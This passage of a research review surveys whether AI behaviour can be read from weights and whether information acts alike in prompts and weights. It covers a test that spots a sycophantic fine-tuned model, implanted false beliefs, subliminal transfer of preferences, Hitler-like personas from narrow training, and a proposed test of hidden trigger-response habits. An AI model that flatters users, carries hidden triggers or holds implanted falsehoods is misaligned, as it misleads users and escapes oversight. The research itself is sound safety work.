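The sycophancy test comes closest to reading a conditional behaviour, one that depends on what the user says. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of 270-million-parameter Gemma models on the same questions. Each question included a suggestion from an unsure user, and one model in each pair learned to give the correct answer while the other learned to repeat the suggestion. Claude had to identify the sycophantic model in each pair without running either.

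It approached this by asking what a sycophant would need. To repeat the user's choice of "B", some attention head must read "B" and make "B" more probable. Gemma uses the same vector $e_i$ for token $i$ at the input and the output, so, leaving out some rescaling, a head's tendency to copy that token is

$$e_i^{\top} W_O W_V\, e_i$$

Claude computed this for answer labels and for random tokens. In each pair, heads in the later layers of the sycophantic model copied the labels much more strongly than those in the other model.

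This is a success at reading behaviour from weights, but a narrow one. Claude made two attempts on each pair and named the same head both times, so the six attempts count as only three results, and guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The honest models did no better than chance on multiple-choice questions, so the contrast was between copying and not copying, rather than between copying and reasoning. Kundu also supplied the token vectors, which Astra may not have had.

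Most importantly, Claude already knew that one of the two models was sycophantic. It only had to identify which one, and it knew which calculation to do because it knew what to look for. Someone examining an unfamiliar model would first have to think of sycophancy, along with everything else that might be wrong.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave less help in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, showing Astra the weights of pairs of language models, or of small additions to a model, as plain text and without any tools for calculation. Astra could sometimes tell which of the two had been altered, but it never worked out what the altered model did or when.

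The same thing happened with new games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes. To hit a mole, the player has to stand on it and choose the action "do nothing". Astra located all nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but it got the rule for hitting moles wrong. It described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and "do nothing" as an action to avoid.

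### Programs that can be read back

A complete rule can be read from the weights in a favourable case. Astra wrote a Breakout network from scratch by planning a strategy and translating it into weights, using 815 of the 20,486 available and leaving the rest at zero. Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to turn the network into a Python program without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. The bricks aren't connected to anything in the network, so they don't affect its moves.

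There is no general obstacle to reading conditional behaviour from weights, but the way gradient descent arranges them makes it difficult. A comparable network trained by trial and error used nearly all of its weights, mostly with small values, and no unit had to have a separate function. An edit can introduce readable structure into a trained model, as when the editors in Skianis and Likas's study wrote the effect of examples into nearly unused units, but we learn little from it about the rest of the model.

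Marasini and colleagues found a similar divide. Frontier models could read small networks and write working ones, but when asked for an impossible change, they could not tell that it was impossible rather than just hard.

### Two repairs for one fault

In the best-known result of Takehi and colleagues, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model that tended to repeat itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra subtracted one direction from the outputs of the MLPs in two middle layers, and the model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

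Astra could also run the model on practice problems, so it wasn't reading from the weights alone. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, complained that the original article made it easy to confuse the two kinds of experiment. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to activation steering, using a direction Astra built from short texts with and without repetition.

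Claude repaired the same fault in Kundu's study by a different route. It left the middle layers alone and worked on the output. It made "Wait", the word with which the model kept restarting its reasoning, less probable, and made the marker that ends the reasoning more probable. It also multiplied all the scores $z$ by a constant $s$. Since

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{s z}{T}\Big) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{z}{T/s}\Big)$$

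this has the same effect on these probabilities as raising the sampling temperature $T$, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%, and the constant alone accounted for a little over a quarter of the gain.

Both repairs worked because the fault was blocking an ability the model already had. Before the repair, every answer the model finished in Kundu's test was correct. But the two edits have almost nothing in common, so neither shows where the weights "contain" the looping. Hase and colleagues had found much the same with facts. A successful edit shows that changing the weights in one place is enough to alter the behaviour, but there may be many such places.

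### What success would look like

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable components and describing how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now prioritises work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

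Part of the motive for reading activations is urgency. Lindsey says that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults. Anthropic also needs to explain particular incidents, which often means finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Translating activations into text has proved easier than producing a full explanation, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. These tools read activations, so they can help explain what a model is doing now, but they don't list what it would do in contexts it has not encountered.

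A fair test of reading conditional behaviour from weights would require predicting the behaviour before anyone runs the model. Researchers could fine-tune a hundred copies of one language model, giving each a harmless habit chosen at random, such as answering in rhyme when a recipe mentions saffron. Analysts would then have to name each copy's trigger and response from its weights. With 1,000 possible triggers and 100 possible responses, a random guess would be right once in 100,000 attempts on average, so even two or three correct answers would be strong evidence. The test should also include copies with ordinary fine-tuning and no special habit, to check whether the analysts report habits that aren't there.

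An easier version would let the reader first run the model on ordinary text, as parameter decomposition does, as long as the text contained none of the triggers. Success would show that components learned from familiar contexts can be used to predict behaviour in unfamiliar ones. That would be nearly as useful to someone responsible for a model's safety as reading the weights alone, and it seems considerably more likely to work.

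## Does information act the same in the prompt as in the weights?

To tell a language model that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, someone can put that sentence in the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. For any single question, some change to the weights would have exactly the same effect as the prompt. But ordinary fine-tuning only makes the sentence itself more probable, and nothing guarantees that the fine-tuned model will answer other questions as the prompted model would.

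### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, with 30 wordings of each fact. For some celebrities, the description always came before the name, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the question followed the same order, the largest model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, accuracy was 0.1%. For celebrities whose names came first in training, accuracy was 50.0% in the same order and 0.0% in reverse, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

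When the prompt included the fact, GPT-3 models of all four sizes reversed it almost every time. This test was much easier, though, because the prompt contained the relevant sentence and three solved examples.

A matrix of stored associations, like the one near the beginning of this report, shows how training could produce this failure. Let $u_A$ be the input vector for A and $v_B$ the output vector for B, all of length 1. Training on "A is B" adds a multiple of $v_B u_A^{\top}$ to the matrix, and

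$$v_B^{\top}(v_B u_A^{\top})\,u_A = 1, \qquad v_A^{\top}(v_B u_A^{\top})\,u_B \approx 0$$

because the vectors of different tokens are nearly at right angles. Going from B to A would take a separate entry, $v_A u_B^{\top}$, and the training loss gives no reason to add one, since the model never has to predict A after B. In a prompt, A and B are both present as tokens, and attention can find either one from the other. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation for real models but leave testing it to others.

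### A comparison with matched data

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison fairer in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts. Separately, they put each whole set in the model's context, or an eighth of the set if it was very large.

| What the model had to infer | After fine-tuning | With the facts in the prompt |
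|---|---|---|
| An invented celebrity's name from the description | Near zero | Near ceiling |
| "Glon are less dangerous than femp" from the reverse comparison | Lower | Somewhat higher |
| "All troff are yomp" from two premises | Above chance | Much higher |
| Reversals within a large, connected body of facts | Above chance | Substantially higher |
| All the properties of a category from one fact about it | Poor | Barely better |

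Random guessing would have picked the right celebrity a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse because it had learned a misleading pattern in training and always preferred names that had come at the end of sentences.

The connected facts described 110 real categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals on these facts. A model that has learned that eagles have wings may use that fact to infer that "eagles are birds", without reversing "birds include eagles".

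On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller Gemini model did better after fine-tuning than with the information in its prompt. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense made the larger model considerably less accurate when it had the facts in its prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues then had a model draw inferences from the training data in its context, and added these to the fine-tuning set. From "trillips are taller than zax", for example, it could write "zax are shorter than trillips". On the reversed celebrities test, fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as prompting, and in many of the other tests it did better. The additions followed from the original facts, so they gave no new information about the invented world. The weights could hold the reversed facts, but training on the original sentences had not put them there.

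On a different kind of task, fine-tuning has the advantage. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave 18 open models strings from artificial languages, each defined by a random grammar. They tested whether a model assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones, some of which were only a few edits away from a grammatical string. When the same strings were used for fine-tuning or placed in the prompt, fine-tuning usually did better on the language those strings came from. On related languages, the two methods did equally well.

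Ghosh and colleagues also explain why earlier comparisons disagree. Some gave one method a larger model or more examples, and others stopped fine-tuning after very few passes through the data. Even in a fair comparison, which method does better should depend on the task. Next-token training directly rewards a model for learning which strings a grammar allows, but it does not reward reversing a sentence.

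### False facts under challenge

A model may repeat a claim, and even reason from it, without holding to it when someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B a set of 24 false facts, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They used a persuasive system prompt, a direct edit of the weights, or fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted.

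Prompting and fine-tuning both affected tasks that never mentioned the fact, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The direct edits mostly did not. Prompted beliefs often collapsed when Slocum and colleagues told the model to distrust its recent training, asked it to criticise text containing the claim, or had another model argue against it. Most fine-tuned beliefs survived these challenges, and the exceptions were blatant falsehoods. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

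These results seem to contradict the reversal curse, since fine-tuned facts here generalised as widely as prompted ones. This is probably because the invented training documents described a whole world in which the fact was true, including its consequences. Fine-tuning on paraphrases of that description generalised less well. But comparing one system prompt with 40,000 documents is not a matched comparison, so the experiment cannot show that facts are firmer because they are in the weights.

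### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a stranger effect of training, subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers alone, and that model often named the cat as its favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that subliminal learning in open models depends heavily on the training method. The rank of a LoRA update is the maximum number of rank-one matrices it can contain. In Qwen2.5-7B, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Much higher ranks weakened the effect, and fine-tuning all the weights removed it.

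The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before the conversation. The table gives the percentage of answers that mentioned a wolf after training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves.

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with no system prompt | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
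| "You are Qwen" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

In each column, the figure is highest where the test prompt matches the training prompt. When Nief and colleagues applied the LoRA update only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. Very little remained when they applied it everywhere except at that word. So a stored preference for an animal can have little effect until the model reads a word unrelated to animals.

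Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning more consistently in GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the conclusion that the effect is an artefact of LoRA applies only to open models.

To compare the routes, one could put the same numbers in the prompt of a model that had not trained on them, then ask about its favourite animal. If the preference appeared, reading the numbers would be enough to produce it. If it didn't, the reason might be that the prompt held too little data. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 lists, which at 50 tokens each come to half a million tokens, several times what Qwen2.5-7B can read at once. For a fair comparison, one would fine-tune another copy on only as many lists as fit in the prompt.

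### Changes of character

Prompting can reproduce another strange effect of narrow training. Earlier researchers fine-tuned models on harmless biographical facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria, and the models took on his character in unrelated conversations. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Berczi, Kim and colleagues put such facts in Llama 3.3 70B's context instead. With about six facts, the model identified as Hitler half the time. As they added more, its score for acceptable answers to five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from 91 to 74. The share of answers in Hitler's character followed the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues.

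Prompting with three other datasets from the same fine-tuning research (German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names) produced essentially no change of character, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that these datasets do not point to a character who is well represented in the pre-training text. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on old bird names sometimes made models behave as though they lived in an earlier century. Fine-tuning also goes through its examples several times, so it may accumulate weak evidence that a model hardly responds to when it reads each example once.

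Berczi and colleagues propose that fine-tuning and prompting add to the same log odds. To test how the two combine, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts and then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers. After two passes of training, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the prompt recovered 68% of the lost score for acceptable answers. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the prompt recovered only 14% of the lost score.

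Simply adding the prompt's effect to the character's log odds could produce this contrast, even if training has not made the character different in kind. Suppose the prompt lowers the log odds by 3. A probability of 71% then falls to 11%, while one of 99% falls only to 83%.

Simple addition does not explain another result. When the training data tied the character to a pair of tags, assistant answers in the prompt that included those tags eliminated the character, but assistant answers without them raised its frequency in tagged questions from 60% to 72%. The model seems to treat evidence from tagged and untagged text separately, so evidence from the prompt cannot be a single quantity that has the same effect everywhere.

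### When the prompt contradicts the weights

If a prompt says that grass is purple, the model has to choose between the prompt and what it learned in training. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept the false claim the same and changed only its authority. Qwen2.5-7B answered "purple" about 90% of the time when the prompt said the grass was definitely purple, and about 14% of the time when the prompt mentioned an unverified rumour.

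To find what carries this difference, they first used prompts that made true claims with high or low authority. The difference between the average activations gave a direction $s$ of length 1 in the residual stream. They then took pairs of prompts with the same false claim and exchanged only the part of the activations that lies along this direction. For a low-authority prompt with activations $h_L$, the new activations are

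$$h_L' = h_L + (s^{\top}h_H - s^{\top}h_L)\,s$$

where $h_H$ comes from the high-authority prompt. They did this at eight layers, and also in the opposite direction.

On average, each exchange reproduced about 34% of the effect of authority in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo. Adding the changes from both exchanges gives 68%, 56% and 30%, where a perfect result would be 200%. Exchanges along random directions did almost nothing. The direction therefore affects the choice, but most of the effect must reach the answer some other way.

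The directions also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap on the same scale, while one learned from materials closed 57%. But when Shih and colleagues inserted values from colour prompts along the materials direction, 68% of the gap closed. Qwen apparently uses a similar signal of authority in both tasks but represents it along different directions.

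In a further test with states and countries, a direction from one task identified high-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, but swapping it at any single layer barely changed the answers. A direction in a model's activations can therefore show how authoritative a claim is without having much influence on whether the model follows the claim.

Authority complicates any comparison of the prompt and the weights. A sentence in a prompt has a speaker and a tone, which the model can consider when it answers. After fine-tuning, the sentence is no longer in the input to be judged, though the training text may have affected how firmly the model holds the claim.

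### Equal answers, unequal evidence

Two models can give the same answer now and still respond differently to what they read next. Someone who has seen one head in two coin tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 should both give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. After one more head, the first person's estimate should rise to 60% and the second's to 51%.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current estimate the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth its weight. To keep this apart from the model's weights, I will call it evidence weight. They gave models a proportion of heads $\pi$, added $m$ new tosses with a proportion $\kappa$, and fitted

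$$\text{new estimate} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa, \qquad \text{evidence weight} = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, $a$ is 64/82 and $S$ is 16/82, so the evidence weight is 64.

Nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters received the 64 tosses either as a full record or as a summary of the counts. Both forms contain the same evidence, but the models treated the record as equivalent to between 20 and 53 tosses and the summary as equivalent to between 9 and 151, depending on the model and the wording of the question. Larger models came no closer to 64. In five of six models, a record and a summary that had led to the same estimate led to different estimates after the same 16 new tosses. The estimate based on the summary shifted more in four of these models, and the estimate based on the record shifted more in the fifth.

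Activation steering could also produce the answer without the resistance to new evidence. In two models with 8 billion parameters, briefly steering the activations changed the estimate as a different record would have. Sixteen new tosses then removed most of the change, but a neutral passage of the same length did not. In Qwen3.8-27B, the change withstood new tosses about as well as one from a real record.

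Li and colleagues think that the models don't keep count of their evidence, but estimate how much there is from the text each time. In support of this, the summary and the record were both worth 58 to 67 tosses when three of the models wrote out the counts while reasoning. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms an evidence weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary less weight than the record.

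None of these beliefs came from fine-tuning, so large differences can arise even when the model's weights are the same. If a model responds differently to challenges to a prompted fact and a trained one, the reason may be that it received the first as a bare statement and the second through thousands of examples.

### Training method or place of storage

Ordinary prompting and fine-tuning differ both in where the information is held (the context or the weights) and in how the model acquires it (by reading it or by learning to predict it). Separating the effects of these differences requires cases that change only one of them.

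Berglund and colleagues tuned a soft prompt for Llama-7B on 30 wordings of one invented fact, leaving the model's weights frozen. The model learned the fact in the trained direction but not in reverse. This failure, known as the reversal curse, therefore appears even when the information is outside the weights, if next-token training put it there.

When a transformer reads a long document, it stores the keys and values that its attention heads compute for each token. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) replaced this store with a much smaller set of trained keys and values and kept the model frozen. When they trained the new set to predict the document's next tokens, the model could recite the document perfectly but answered other kinds of questions poorly. They then trained such a set on conversations about the document, using context distillation to imitate the model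 with the document in its prompt. This matched ordinary prompting with about a thirty-ninth of the memory.

| How training put the information there | In the weights | In trained vectors outside the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the original text | Cannot reverse invented facts | Cannot reverse an invented fact, or recites a document but answers other questions poorly |
| Learning from what the model infers or answers with the text in context | Reverses invented facts | Answers varied questions as well as with the document in the prompt |

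The results differ much more between rows than between columns, which suggests that the training method causes most of the failure to generalise. The comparison is rough because the results come from different models and tests.

Other changes to training support the same conclusion. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and found that the models did far better on reversals. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model with a different training objective, and 0% for Llama. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

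Where information is stored probably matters too. Eyuboglu and colleagues also stored documents in LoRA updates, which did worse than the trained keys and values both on questions like those in training and on others. A falsehood in the prompt also competes with whatever the unchanged weights hold about the truth, whereas fine-tuning can change that knowledge directly. This may partly explain why the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues instilled by prompting were so easily overturned.

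Other failures occur because a model cannot retrieve a fact that its weights hold. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained small transformers on invented subjects and their attributes, with filler text that indicated which attribute came next. The networks learned the facts, but when a prompt only listed pairs, like "Colosseum, Italy", they could not give the matching attribute of another subject. Fine-tuning on such lists for half the subjects fixed this for the other half as well. The networks had therefore already stored the facts but could not retrieve them from that kind of prompt.

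The reversal curse does not seem to happen just because the model hasn't learned how to reverse facts. Berglund and colleagues included other celebrities in the training data whose facts appeared in both orders, which should have taught the model to do this, but it made no difference.

A fuller experiment would store the same invented facts in a LoRA update and in trained keys and values of equal size. Researchers would train one version of each store on the original sentences and another by distillation. They would then test all four versions, along with the original model with the sentences in its prompt, on reversals, objections and new evidence. The training method would be responsible if the two distilled versions behaved like each other and unlike the rest, and the place of storage would be responsible if the two LoRA versions did.

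The distillation would have to include conversations in which someone disputes the facts. Otherwise, if the student and the prompted model respond differently when challenged, it might only be because the student was never trained on how the prompted model responds to objections. Li and colleagues propose a related test in which both models store the information in their weights. They would fine-tune one model on examples of coin tosses and another directly on the resulting probability, then compare how quickly each moves away from the same initial estimate when new tosses contradict it.
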